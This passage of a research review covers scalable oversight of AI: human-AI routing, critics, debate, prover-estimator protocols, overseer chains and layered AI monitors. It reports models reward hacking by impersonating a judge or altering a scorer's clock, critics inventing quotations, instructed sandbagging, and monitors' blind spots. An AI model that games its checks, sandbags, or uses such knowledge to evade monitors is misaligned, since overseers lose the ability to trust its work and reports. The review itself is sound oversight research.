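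On the robot tasks, combining the verdicts lost useful human corrections. In one group of these tasks, people correctly refused 48 unsafe instructions that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that people accepted. But Sonnet often gave the same wrong answer every time the researchers sampled it. The self-consistency rule treated that agreement as high confidence and kept Sonnet's answer, discarding 39 human corrections on unsafe tasks. Another rule, fitted to earlier data with Google's Gemini 3 Flash as the AI judge, chose the AI every time, so it missed all 418 cases that only the people had got right.

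Shi and colleagues also had a language model read each question and decide who should answer it, using patterns from Xu and colleagues' study. For instance, they told the model to give people the cases of social manipulation. On average this did no better than the AI alone, so the patterns from one set of tasks didn't carry over well to the other.

The study gives a reason to keep looking for better routers. Human and AI errors had a correlation of about 0.41, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet's and Gemini's errors. A perfect router choosing between people and one of the models would score 78% to 79%, while one choosing between the two models would score 74.9%. People were slightly less accurate than either model but more useful as a second judge. This is evidence against assuming that a second AI model can replace a person as a check on the first.

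### Assistance can remove the disagreements that matter

Shi and colleagues tested two forms of assistance. In one, Sonnet offered up to three possible answers in random order, with a short reason for each but without showing its confidence in them. In the other, Gemini divided the question into smaller ones, answered those it was confident about and left the rest to the person.

Average accuracy was about the same for unaided committees (62.5%), those given a list of answers (61.7%) and those given smaller questions (64.5%). But on the items Sonnet got wrong, people's accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% when they saw Sonnet's list. On the items Gemini got wrong, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8% when they saw Gemini's smaller questions. People did better on the items the model got right, which roughly made up for the loss.

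For a system that combines human and AI verdicts, the loss matters more than the average suggests. Sonnet was wrong on 34.7% of items. With assistance, the share of those items that people judged correctly fell from 36.7% to 20.6%, so the share of all items on which a person could correct Sonnet fell from 12.7% to about 7.1%. Assistance therefore removed over two fifths of what could be gained by a perfect router, which picks the correct verdict whenever the two differ. People agreed with the AI more often, so their verdicts added less to its own.

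In one example, a user asked a chatbot which statement about eating disorders matched "my demographic trend". The chatbot picked an answer that made sense only if the user was male. When the user asked about this directly, it replied that it had no information about their gender. All three unaided raters correctly called the reply deceptive. The three assisted raters saw an argument that the reply was truthful and an argument that it wasn't, and two of them chose the wrong one. Assisted raters often made this mistake in this task. When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but the list also contained the right one, only 11% of those who chose from the list picked the right one.

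These comparisons provide weaker evidence than a controlled experiment would. The researchers collected each condition in a separate study and can't confirm that they assigned people at random. The assistants also had no web search, although the AI judges did on some tasks. On one set of factual questions, committees that saw Sonnet's list scored 26.3 points lower than unaided ones, and a better-informed assistant might have lowered scores less.

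Xu and colleagues found a milder version of the same problem. When they showed people the AI's two most likely answers on questions where its confidence was low, the average person's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI had got right and by 5.3 points on the others. The second increase could be due to chance, so people had mostly become better at adopting the AI's correct answers.

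Dividing a task into smaller questions can also fail by leaving out the question that matters. In Xu and colleagues' version, the AI turned a suspicious conversation about gardening into questions about gardening, and did not ask anyone whether the chatbot was being deceptive. The method got none of the 17 deception cases in the low-confidence test right, while unaided people got nine. It helped with some tasks that divide naturally, though, such as searching for several separate facts.

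### Why the results differ

The table compares the three studies, and its last column gives the change from routing relative to the better single judge. For Jain and colleagues and Xu and colleagues, this column covers routing to unaided people. For Shi and colleagues, it gives the average over all 260 configurations, half of which used assisted people.

| Study | Items | AI alone | People alone | Opportunity | Change from routing |
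|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% | at most 12.3% | +1.6 points |
| Xu and colleagues | 952 | 68.9% | 49.9% | 8.9% | +0.4 points |
| Shi and colleagues | 3,957 (3,163 for routing overall) | 65.3% | 62.5% | 12.7% | −0.3 points on average |

The routers' small gains can't be mainly due to a lack of room for improvement. Shi and colleagues found plenty of room, with people and AI almost equally accurate, but their routers captured very little of the possible gain. In Xu and colleagues' study, the AI's large lead in accuracy did limit the routers, because sending a case to a much weaker judge is rarely worth the risk. But even there, a perfect router would have gained over twenty times as much as the real ones did.

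How closely the AI's confidence tracks its accuracy seems to matter most. Jain and colleagues used a single kind of task and an AI trained for it, and the AI's confidence tracked its accuracy fairly closely. The later studies pooled very different tasks, and 80% confidence may correspond to one level of accuracy on a trivia question and another on a transcript that hides sabotage. Shi and colleagues could rescale the scores to look accurate across all the tasks together, but within individual tasks, confidence and accuracy still differed by 14 to 18 points on average.

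The later studies also used a harder test, fitting their thresholds on one set of items and scoring them on another. This probably explains some but not all of the difference. Jain and colleagues kept the same 62% threshold for their third wave, and routing to newly collected human ratings still beat the AI. However, this was only a partial check, because the sentences and the AI's verdicts were the same as before.

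The three studies disagree less about assistance than their headline results suggest. All three found that showing people the AI's proposed answers helps mainly when those answers are right. The only form of assistance that worked in the first study was evidence on its own, which neither later study tested. It is unknown whether evidence alone would help someone judge an agent's transcript, and it isn't obvious what would serve as the equivalent of a quotation from a reliable website.

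Rishub Jain was a lead author of the first study and led the other two, so the weaker results come from overlapping teams using similar methods. The studies also share a limitation, because all three used paid members of the public as raters, and experts might correct errors that these raters could not.

Shi and colleagues' 12.7% estimate of the opportunity partly reflects which tasks they chose. They wanted tasks that left room for improvement, so they looked for ones where a test model scored below 70%. They rejected a test of finding backdoors in code, for example, because the model already scored 95.8%, which left people at most 4.2 points to add. The estimate therefore applies to tasks that are hard for AI and should not be expected to hold for oversight work in general.

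### Earlier experiments in which a person had the last word

Earlier research also found it hard to beat the better judge. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The tasks ranged from medical diagnosis to spotting fake reviews, and each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together.

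On average, people and AI together did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. That gap was small but statistically significant, at 0.23 standard deviations. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, so the results apply to assistance and provide little evidence about routing.

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, the combination beat both, by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI did, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI. They cite a study that used the same set-up for different tasks. When classifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people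 scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%.

If this pattern holds, the common arrangement in which AI advises and a person decides will become less accurate relative to the AI alone as AI overtakes people on more tasks. Routing can partly avoid this by giving people only the cases where they are still the better judges. Jain and colleagues needed routing because assisted people who judged every sentence didn't match the AI.

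Participants in the experiments may also have had too little chance to learn when to trust the AI. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. Only ten included conditions in which participants found out whether their answers were right. Participants typically worked through about 30 cases in one session, with no practice or feedback.

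Vaccaro and colleagues found that AI explanations made no significant difference overall. When Berger and colleagues separated the results by feedback, explanations were associated with a gain of 0.30 standard deviations where people had feedback and a loss of 0.31 where they didn't. The gain is uncertain because it rests on 24 results and its plausible range includes zero. None of the experiments deliberately varied feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain the pattern.

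The idea is still plausible, because someone who never learns when the AI was wrong can't work out which of its explanations to distrust. Overseers often lack this information. A fact-checker can learn the right answer within minutes, but a reviewer who approves an agent's work may learn of a mistake only after it causes an incident, or never.

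## Helping people judge work beyond their own ability

Sending a case to a person makes sense only if they have a fair chance of judging it correctly. As AI systems improve, overseers will more often face work that they couldn't have produced and whose faults they might not notice. Most proposals for handling this assume that checking work is easier than producing it. If so, someone who couldn't have written a proof or a security patch may still be able to oversee one, as long as the check consists of questions they can answer.

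### When checking is easier than producing

The assumption that work is easier to check than to do clearly holds for some tasks. For example, no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer find two very large prime numbers from their product in a reasonable time. But anyone can check a proposed pair by multiplying them and comparing the result with the original product.

The assumption is less reliable when the overseer has to establish that something has no faults. One failing test proves that a program has a bug, but a reviewer who reads the whole program and finds nothing may have missed one. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), contractors with a median of five years' Python programming experience spent about fifty minutes reviewing each short piece of code and still missed many bugs that AI models caught. An agent's output is usually much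 longer, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) notes that even an expert would have great difficulty judging it directly.

### Proof checkers

Checking work is easiest to separate from producing it in mathematics, because software can do most of the checking. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes Lean as a programming language and proof assistant. It lets mathematicians write definitions, theorems and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. Someone supplies a statement and a proof, and Lean tests whether each step follows from the ones before it. Lean addresses what *From Trust to Verification* (Simons Foundation, 2026) calls a "trust bottleneck", which arises because no mathematician can personally verify every result they rely on.

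Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes AxiomProver, an AI system that translates a problem from ordinary language into the formal language Lean and looks for a proof. A separate checker then verifies every step. The checker is unlikely to miss an error in the proof, but it doesn't check the translation. In Lean, for example, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, so a formula copied from a textbook may have a different meaning than its author intended. The checker would still accept a valid proof of it. People therefore have to check that the formal statement matches the question they wanted to answer.

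OpenAI's release of mathematical results in October 2026 shows how important that check is. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports that the company posted 722 manuscripts on 372 problems and withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematicians' blog about Lean, around 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, but the three withdrawn ones had none. Lean is good at catching sign errors because a step with the wrong sign normally doesn't follow from the previous one.

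However, "some Lean code" may cover less than a reader assumes. In a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on Mastodon, the blog counts 290 theorems with Lean code and finds that in around 38 cases, or 13%, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered everything. Xena recommends several tests before anyone relies on AI-written Lean code, and reported in November that nobody had yet run them systematically on this collection.

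Comparing a statement with a conjecture takes far less work than checking a long proof, but it still takes someone who understands both. Outside mathematics, writing the statement can be the hard part. To ask for a proof that its payment code never charges the same order twice, the online shop would first have to define "the same order" and decide what should happen if a customer cancels, gets a refund and buys again. For work such as a research plan or legal advice, nobody knows how to write a complete formal statement of what makes it good.

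### An AI critic that lists flaws

When no proof checker applies, an AI critic can show a person where to look for flaws. It takes a question and a proposed answer and returns a list of alleged flaws, each attached to a quotation from the answer. The person reads the quoted passages and decides which flaws are real. This can fail if the critic leaves out a serious flaw or invents one that the person can't dismiss.

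McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI built a critic of this kind, called CriticGPT. To get examples with known faults, they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug as if they had found it in a review. They also asked the contractors to choose bugs that an existing critic missed in at least one of three attempts. The contractors then rated several critiques of the altered code, and the researchers trained CriticGPT to produce critiques that would score well.

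In blind comparisons, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time on code with naturally occurring errors, and preferred AI critiques over 80% of the time on code with inserted bugs. But the AI critics also invented more bugs and raised more trivial complaints than people did. A longer list of complaints is more likely to include the real bug and also more likely to include a false one.

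In another test, contractors started from CriticGPT's comments and could delete, edit or add to them. Their reviews were more complete than those of contractors working alone. They were about as complete as CriticGPT's own reviews but contained fewer invented bugs. The contractors often deleted comments but less often added any, so the AI found most of the problems and people improved the reviews mainly by removing false alarms.

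The researchers also tried CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a human rater had marked as flawless, most of them unrelated to code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, another person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Second raters who reviewed "flawless" answers without a critique lowered the rating that much in only 6% of cases. The 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, so comparing the two figures doesn't cleanly measure how much critiques help people. Still, flagging suspicious answers is useful when people can't reread them all.

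These experiments used short pieces of code, and McAleese and colleagues did not investigate bugs that spread across many lines of a program. As models improve, they may make mistakes that are harder to find. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites earlier evidence that larger models produce work that is harder to criticise but are also better critics. Whether critics keep up depends on which effect is larger.

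### Debate before a weaker judge

If a critic invents a flaw, the person has to notice without help that the flaw isn't real. Debate adds a second AI with a reason to object. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in 2018. Two AI systems defend different answers to a question, or one defends an answer while the other attacks it. A judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, reads the exchange and picks the winner. When developers use debate for training, the winner gets the reward, so each side gains by exposing the other's mistakes. The method relies on lies being harder to defend than to refute, and it fails when the judge finds a bad argument more convincing than a good one.

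Early experiments gave mixed results, which seem to depend on what the judge could see. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debate helped when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. A study led by Zachary Kenton the same year found that without hidden material, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. Some of the early success may therefore have come from debaters quoting useful passages that the judge couldn't otherwise see. An overseer checking a difficult proof, by contrast, usually has the whole text but can't follow it. Debate also didn't help in the fact-checking experiment, where raters saw one round.

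#### Human judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on 507 people without hiding any text from them. The debates covered unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Each participant chose between a true and a false statement, read three rounds of debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers selected participants so that about half began with a false general belief about the topic.

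Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. In a comparison group, where a single AI adviser argued for one of the statements, true or false, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Much of the rise in the debate group could have happened without the debate, because people who ignored it and guessed again at random would also have gone from 41.3% to about 50%. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, which is too few to show that 57.6% is better than guessing.

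A larger pool of judges gives firmer evidence that debate helps modestly. It adds people who read a debate before discussing it in a group, and 61.3% of the pool chose correctly after reading. Judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 did better, with 75% choosing correctly, though only 27.6% of judges were that confident. When several people's verdicts were combined in a vote weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Group discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy further.

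Nobody told the debaters in that experiment to manipulate the judge. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when one debater tries to. Its 369 participants read debates about detective stories, with one AI accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to add length, jargon, logical fallacies or repeated appeals to its opening points. These tricks shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them, whether or not that side was right.

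A typical attempt at manipulation might have less effect, because the researchers kept only rewrites that changed the verdict of at least one of six AI judges. But the debaters were following instructions, and a model trained against human judges could discover better tricks. Only 30% of participants correctly identified which side had used a trick.

Participants were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Speaking order may not fully explain this gap. The same side always went first in any given story, so the truthful side may have had easier stories when it spoke first. Across both orders, participants were right only about half the time. Those whose explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. This doesn't prove that drawing people's attention to evidence would help, but that would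 be easy to test.

#### AI judges

If people are too slow to judge every debate, developers will want weaker AI models to do it. Results with these judges vary by model. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. These models already knew most of the answers, so the test shows little about problems beyond their ability.

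Elasky and colleagues had weaker judges evaluate a stronger model's answers to harder programming and logic tasks. In three of five pairings, adding a critic made judges 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to approve a wrong answer than when they read only a defense of it. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims. In the other two pairings, adding a critic made no difference. The critic had no clear advantage over the judge, and judges did less checking of their own after reading its view. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but a developer could test whether both conditions hold before relying on a critic.

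Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds added no measurable benefit. So when the debaters aren't being trained, a single critique may work as well as a full debate and use fewer resources.

A model trained on an AI judge's scores may learn to raise those scores without doing better work, which researchers call reward hacking. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* by training a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini judge's verdicts as its only reward. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only for measurement.

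Without a critic, the solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and did so in about 90% of its answers by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's scores rose while the solver's accuracy fell. In the debate version, the same model also learned to act as a critic, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. The judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed 45% of the gap. It matters more that accuracy stayed near its peak, because developers couldn't tell when to stop training on tasks with no known answers.

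The critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early trials it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, until the researchers limited its length. Limits of up to 150 words worked but leave little room to explain a subtle mistake. With a deliberately weakened judge, the critic often bluffed and even invented quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply improved the results in that setting, although extra rounds hadn't helped in Elasky and colleagues' experiments without training.

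Kenton and colleagues also found that recognising an error is easier than convincing someone else of it. They trained a critic on the correct answers to classify solutions as right or wrong, and it learned to do this well. When they instead rewarded it for leading the judge to the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. This may be partly because the judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, and flawed reasoning can still reach a right answer. A judge who finds a flaw may therefore have to solve the whole problem, in which case checking a solution is no easier than producing one.

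### Breaking work into parts that a person can check

Sometimes a person can check any single step of a task, but there are too many steps to check them all. Decomposition splits a claim about the whole task into smaller claims that together support it, and keeps splitting until each claim is simple enough for a person to judge. If two debaters disagree, they can narrow the dispute to one of these claims, so the person only has to judge that one.

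*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that submits a large code change. A second AI objects that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first traces the calculation step by step, and the second disputes a step that uses a software library. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the live system runs a different version. A person can settle the dispute by looking up the version number, without understanding the rest of the change.

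This can save a lot of work, because debaters who halve the disputed part in each round need only 20 rounds to get from a million steps to one. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures the saving by how many bits of the debate a judge must inspect to decide correctly, and finds that very few can be enough even for complex tasks.

Decomposition can fail at the first step by leaving out the question that matters, as when the AI in Xu and colleagues' experiment turned a suspicious chat into questions about gardening. It can also fail when the parts cover everything but nobody can find the false one. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a huge number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can use a quick test to learn that the claim is false, but the test doesn't reveal the factors. The dishonest debater splits the claim into ten parts, each stating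 that there are no factors in a different tenth of the possible range. The opponent knows that at least one part is false but would have to factor the number to say which. If the opponent challenges a true part, the dishonest debater wins.

Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. A debater could avoid it by writing out a complete argument that a person can check, but this gives up the saving. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose another solution, prover-estimator debate, in which the opponent doesn't have to find the false part. It works as follows:

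1. The prover gives an answer, and the estimator gives a probability that the claim is true.
2. The prover splits the claim into smaller ones, and the estimator gives a probability for each.
3. The prover picks one of these and can argue that its probability is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process on that claim until it is simple enough for a person to judge.

The prover's reward grows with the error in the estimator's probability, but only if the prover correctly identified whether that probability was too high or too low. The error is measured against the estimator's later probabilities until the final round, when it is measured against the person's judgement.

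If exactly one of the ten claims about factors is false, the estimator can give each a 90% chance of being true. Neither the estimator nor the prover can locate the false claim, so whichever one the prover picks is probably true, and the estimate for it is only 10 percentage points too low. If the prover splits that claim into ten and hides the flaw again, the error shrinks to about one point, so the prover gains very little by hiding the flaw.

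A dishonest estimator can attack a sound argument by giving low probabilities to many of its parts. The honest prover can be sure of winning only if its argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the parts don't add up to a large doubt about the whole. If each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes must be at most ρ × ε, where a smaller ρ means a more stable argument.

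Suppose two thirds of published studies find that a drug works. A critic would have to overturn a quarter of the favourable studies to remove that majority. A 25% chance of error in each favourable study could therefore be enough to overturn the conclusion for certain, so ρ = 4. In an argument with ten steps that must all be right, a 10% chance of error in each step could be enough, so ρ = 10.

The theory guarantees an honest prover an average reward of at least

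1 / ρ^(*d* + 1)

where *d* is the number of levels of splitting. With three levels, this is 1/256 for the argument about the drug and 1/10,000 for the ten-step argument. The estimator has to keep a dishonest prover's gains below this amount, which takes much more computation when the amount is tiny. Its work also grows exponentially with the number of parts in each split, so the splits must be small.

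If a correct argument has no stable decomposition, the protocol rejects it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safer mistake, because the protocol can't distinguish such an argument from a dishonest one. The prover must also be able to answer every part it uses. So far the method is theoretical, with no experiments. An earlier version of the theory defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and the researchers corrected the error in a version dated July 2026.

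### Chains of overseers

All these methods need an AI helper that is both capable enough and honest. One way to get stronger helpers is to build a chain. People use a model they trust to oversee a somewhat stronger one and, if that goes well, the stronger model oversees the next. People directly check only the start of the chain, and each later link depends on the one before it.

Engels and colleagues estimate how often such a chain would succeed. They had AI models play games in which one side tries to get away with something and the other tries to stop it. The results gave each model two Elo scores, the kind of rating that chess uses, for its skill in each role. If the overseer's score is *G* and its opponent's is *H*, the overseer's chance of winning is

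1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and an overseer 400 points behind has a 9% chance. The researchers then compared these scores with each model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. They modeled play as poor below some minimum ability, then improving steadily with ability until it reaches a ceiling.

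The table gives their estimates for a final system 400 points above the first overseer in general ability.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success | Effect of greater general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Join four other players in finding the one secret enemy | 13.5% | Both roles improve, the overseer's faster |
| Debate | Choose the correct side | 51.7% | Judges improve, debaters stay level |
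| Backdoor Code | Spot hidden behaviour in a short program | 10.0% | Attackers improve much faster |
| Wargames | Stop an AI escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% | Overseers improve, the escaping AI stays level |

Debate's 51.7% success rate is barely better than guessing, because a judge who tossed a coin would win half the time. The other games have far lower success rates, but an overseer playing at random would almost never win them.

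The other differences depend on which side starts ahead and which gains more from general ability. In Backdoor Code, overseers started ahead but attackers caught up, mainly because stronger models were better at writing backdoors that worked. Their working backdoors were no harder to detect than those from weaker models. In Wargames, overseers gained more from general ability, but the low success rate implies that they started far behind. An average across the four games would therefore be a poor guide to a new oversight task.

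Splitting oversight into more steps makes each step smaller, but every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose first that neither side has an advantage when the two models are equally capable, and that each side's skill rises point for point with its general ability. Overseeing a system 400 points stronger in one step succeeds 9% of the time. With two steps of 200 points, each succeeds 24% of the time and both succeed 6% of the time, so the extra step lowers the chance of success.

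Now suppose the overseer has a 400-point advantage against an equally capable opponent. One step across the full gap succeeds 50% of the time. Two smaller steps succeed 76% of the time each, or 58% together, while three succeed 56% of the time together. A chain can therefore only extend an advantage that overseers already have.

Engels and colleagues measured only single games and calculated the success of whole chains from them. The calculation assumes that the steps are independent, but a mistake at one step could affect all the later ones. The researchers also told the opponents to deceive or escape, and a model that had learned such behaviour in training might be harder or easier to catch.

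## AI monitors and investigators, with people behind them

Nearly everything a company's agents do is harmless, so running a critic or a debate on every transcript would waste most of the effort. Developers instead check in layers. The first layer uses little compute and covers every transcript, while people, in the last layer, review the fewest cases. Investigators use a similar arrangement after an incident, with AI models searching records too long for people to read.

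### What each layer passes on

The first layer can be a filter made of fixed rules. At the online shop, it would check every action the shop's agents take, let through commands that only read files, and send any command that touches the customer database to the next layer. A filter takes almost no compute to run, but whatever it lets through skips the later layers. For this reason, Claude Code drops some of its users' own rules when they switch to auto mode. Many users had given the agent blanket permission to run commands, and Anthropic explains that, under those rules, the commands that can do the most damage would never have reached the AI classifier.

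The second layer is an AI monitor that reads what the filter passes on. A long transcript may not fit into the monitor's input, so the nonprofit evaluator METR (2025) cuts transcripts into chunks and repeats the first five messages in each chunk to show the monitor the task. The monitor returns a score from 0 to 10 and a short reason. It could still miss misconduct that spans several chunks.

Showing the monitor more of the transcript doesn't always help. Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but none of the agent's explanations, because an explanation claiming that the user had already agreed could lead the classifier to a bad decision. It also doesn't receive the files and web pages the agent reads, since an attacker could have planted instructions in them. When Anthropic tried including the explanations and the agent's tool outputs, the classifier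 became worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user had asked for.

In the third layer, a stronger model re-examines whatever the monitor flagged. It can spend longer on each case, dismiss flags that have an innocent explanation and rank the rest by severity. Anthropic used a model to grade flagged Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 on a 0-to-10 scale. A 0 meant an action the user could fully undo, a 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live database, and a 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company. Anthropic did this to study its own product, but such grades would also let human reviewers start with the worst cases.

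A person reviewing a case usually sees an AI-written account of it first. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works for customers who have Claude operate a computer. A model condenses each interaction, which can be hundreds of thousands of tokens long, into a summary of a few hundred tokens. Hundreds of these summaries fit into a single input, so a model can then write a report on everything one user has done. The report assigns a level of harm and cites representative interactions.

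Summarising the summaries can reveal harm that no single interaction shows. One request to click a button on a website could be part of a software test, but many similar requests could come from a click farm that defrauds advertisers. The system also flagged some dangerous purchases that weren't on its list of harms, because its instructions also covered reporting anything overtly harmful.

The human reviewer starts with the report. If it suggests a violation, they open the cited interactions and a random sample of others. The sample helps them notice if the model has cited unrepresentative examples. This protects users against false accusations, but it does less to catch a harmful user whose report looks innocent, because the reviewer doesn't open that user's interactions.

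The method therefore depends on accurate summaries. When Anthropic's staff compared summaries of single interactions with the originals, they judged 96% accurate enough for deciding whether there was harm, and 98% complete enough. At 96% accuracy, a report that draws on 300 summaries will include about 12 that are too inaccurate. That probably matters little when a user does the same thing hundreds of times, but an inaccurate summary could hide a single serious act.

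### Why rare misconduct swamps reviewers

Suppose the shop's agents produce a million transcripts and 0.1% of them contain misconduct. This share is called the base rate. The monitor detects 80% of the misconduct and has a false-alarm rate of 5%, so it flags:

- 800 of the 1,000 transcripts that contain misconduct
- 49,950 of the 999,000 harmless transcripts

Only 800 of the 50,750 flags, or 1.6%, are real. If a person spends five minutes on each flag, reviewing them all takes about 4,200 hours, or two years of full-time work. The 200 cases that the monitor misses don't reach a person. The monitor still saves a great deal of labour, because spending five minutes on every transcript would take 83,000 hours.

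For a base rate *b*, a detection rate *d* and a false-alarm rate *f*, the share of flags that are real is

*b* × *d* / (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

When misconduct is rare, the share of flags that are correct depends mostly on the false-alarm rate. Detecting every case would raise that share only from 1.6% to 2%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% would raise it to 14% and reduce review time to about 480 hours. A monitor can also look much better in a test than in use, because misconduct may be more common in the test. If half the test transcripts contain misconduct, 94% of the same monitor's flags are correct.

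In Anthropic's tests of Claude Code's auto mode, a second AI layer removed about 95% of the first layer's false alarms, but also 11% of its correct flags. The table applies those rates to the shop's million transcripts.

| | Monitor alone | Monitor and second check |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases flagged | 800 | 711 |
| False alarms | 49,950 | 2,351 |
| Share of flags that are real | 1.6% | 23% |
| Human reviewing time | 4,229 hours | 255 hours |
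| Real cases that no person sees | 200 | 289 |

The second check saves almost 4,000 hours of human work and loses 89 real cases, or about 45 hours for each case lost. The shop might accept this if the lost cases were minor breaches of its rules, but not if they included the theft of customer data. The number lost is also very uncertain, because Anthropic measured these rates on single actions instead of whole transcripts, and the rise in the miss rate comes from five or six actions out of 52. On 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, the second check removed only about 4% of the correct flags.

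A second check may be more likely to discard misconduct that the user appears to have agreed to. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. A model that reasons for longer may have more chances to reach this kind of wrong conclusion, which could be part of why the second check misses real cases.

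The second check receives only what the monitor flagged, so it can't recover anything the monitor missed. Anthropic therefore tunes its first check to flag too much. The shop would also need to audit some of the transcripts that its layers had cleared, or it could not know that 289 cases had been missed.

### How much monitors catch

Measuring a monitor's detection and false-alarm rates requires transcripts that people have labelled. In October 2025, METR released MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts), which contains 10,919 transcripts of 21 models working on software and research tasks. People had reviewed 2,690 of them, and METR tested its monitors on those.

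METR was mainly interested in reward hacking and sandbagging. Reward hacking means evading the rules of a task. For example, one agent that had to make a training script run faster submitted the original, untrained model as its result. Sandbagging means deliberately performing worse than one can. A model might sandbag to hide a dangerous ability from its evaluators, for example by making the mistakes a weaker model would make.

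The collection includes 103 cases of agents reward hacking without being told to. METR did not find a similar number of natural sandbagging cases, so it produced most of its sandbagging examples by instructing Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sabotage tasks, refuse certain tasks or give up. Claude's written reasoning often mentioned these instructions, so METR had another model edit the reasoning to make the sandbagging look unprompted.

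METR's best monitors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging at a false-alarm rate of 5%. METR chose that rate because it produced roughly as many false alarms as its researchers had time to review during an evaluation. Someone with more reviewers, or with more to lose from a missed case, could choose a higher rate.

At a 5% false-alarm rate, the monitor would wrongly flag about 51 of the 1,014 harmless transcripts in the reviewed part. It would also correctly flag about 90 of the 103 cases of reward hacking, so nearly two thirds of its flags would be correct. If only 0.1% of transcripts contained reward hacking, just 1.7% of the same monitor's flags would be correct. METR warns that the frequencies in its collection don't indicate how common these behaviours are.

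The monitors also missed some obvious cases. One agent had to make a program run faster. Instead, it changed the scorer's clock so that the program appeared to run a thousand times faster, and it said so in a code comment. The monitor, OpenAI's o4-mini, gave the transcript a score of 0 and wrote that the agent hadn't interfered with any timers. A person who read only this explanation would have had no reason to investigate.

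Seeing the agent's reasoning made little difference to how well monitors caught reward hacking, which is usually visible in the agent's code, although METR had few cases to test this on. Hiding the reasoning made monitors less accurate at detecting sandbagging, because an agent that does badly on purpose can look just like one that isn't very good. What a monitor should be shown may therefore depend on the kind of misconduct. Anthropic's classifier has to stop dangerous commands and can judge those without the agent's explanations, but a monitor for sandbagging has to work out what the agent intended.

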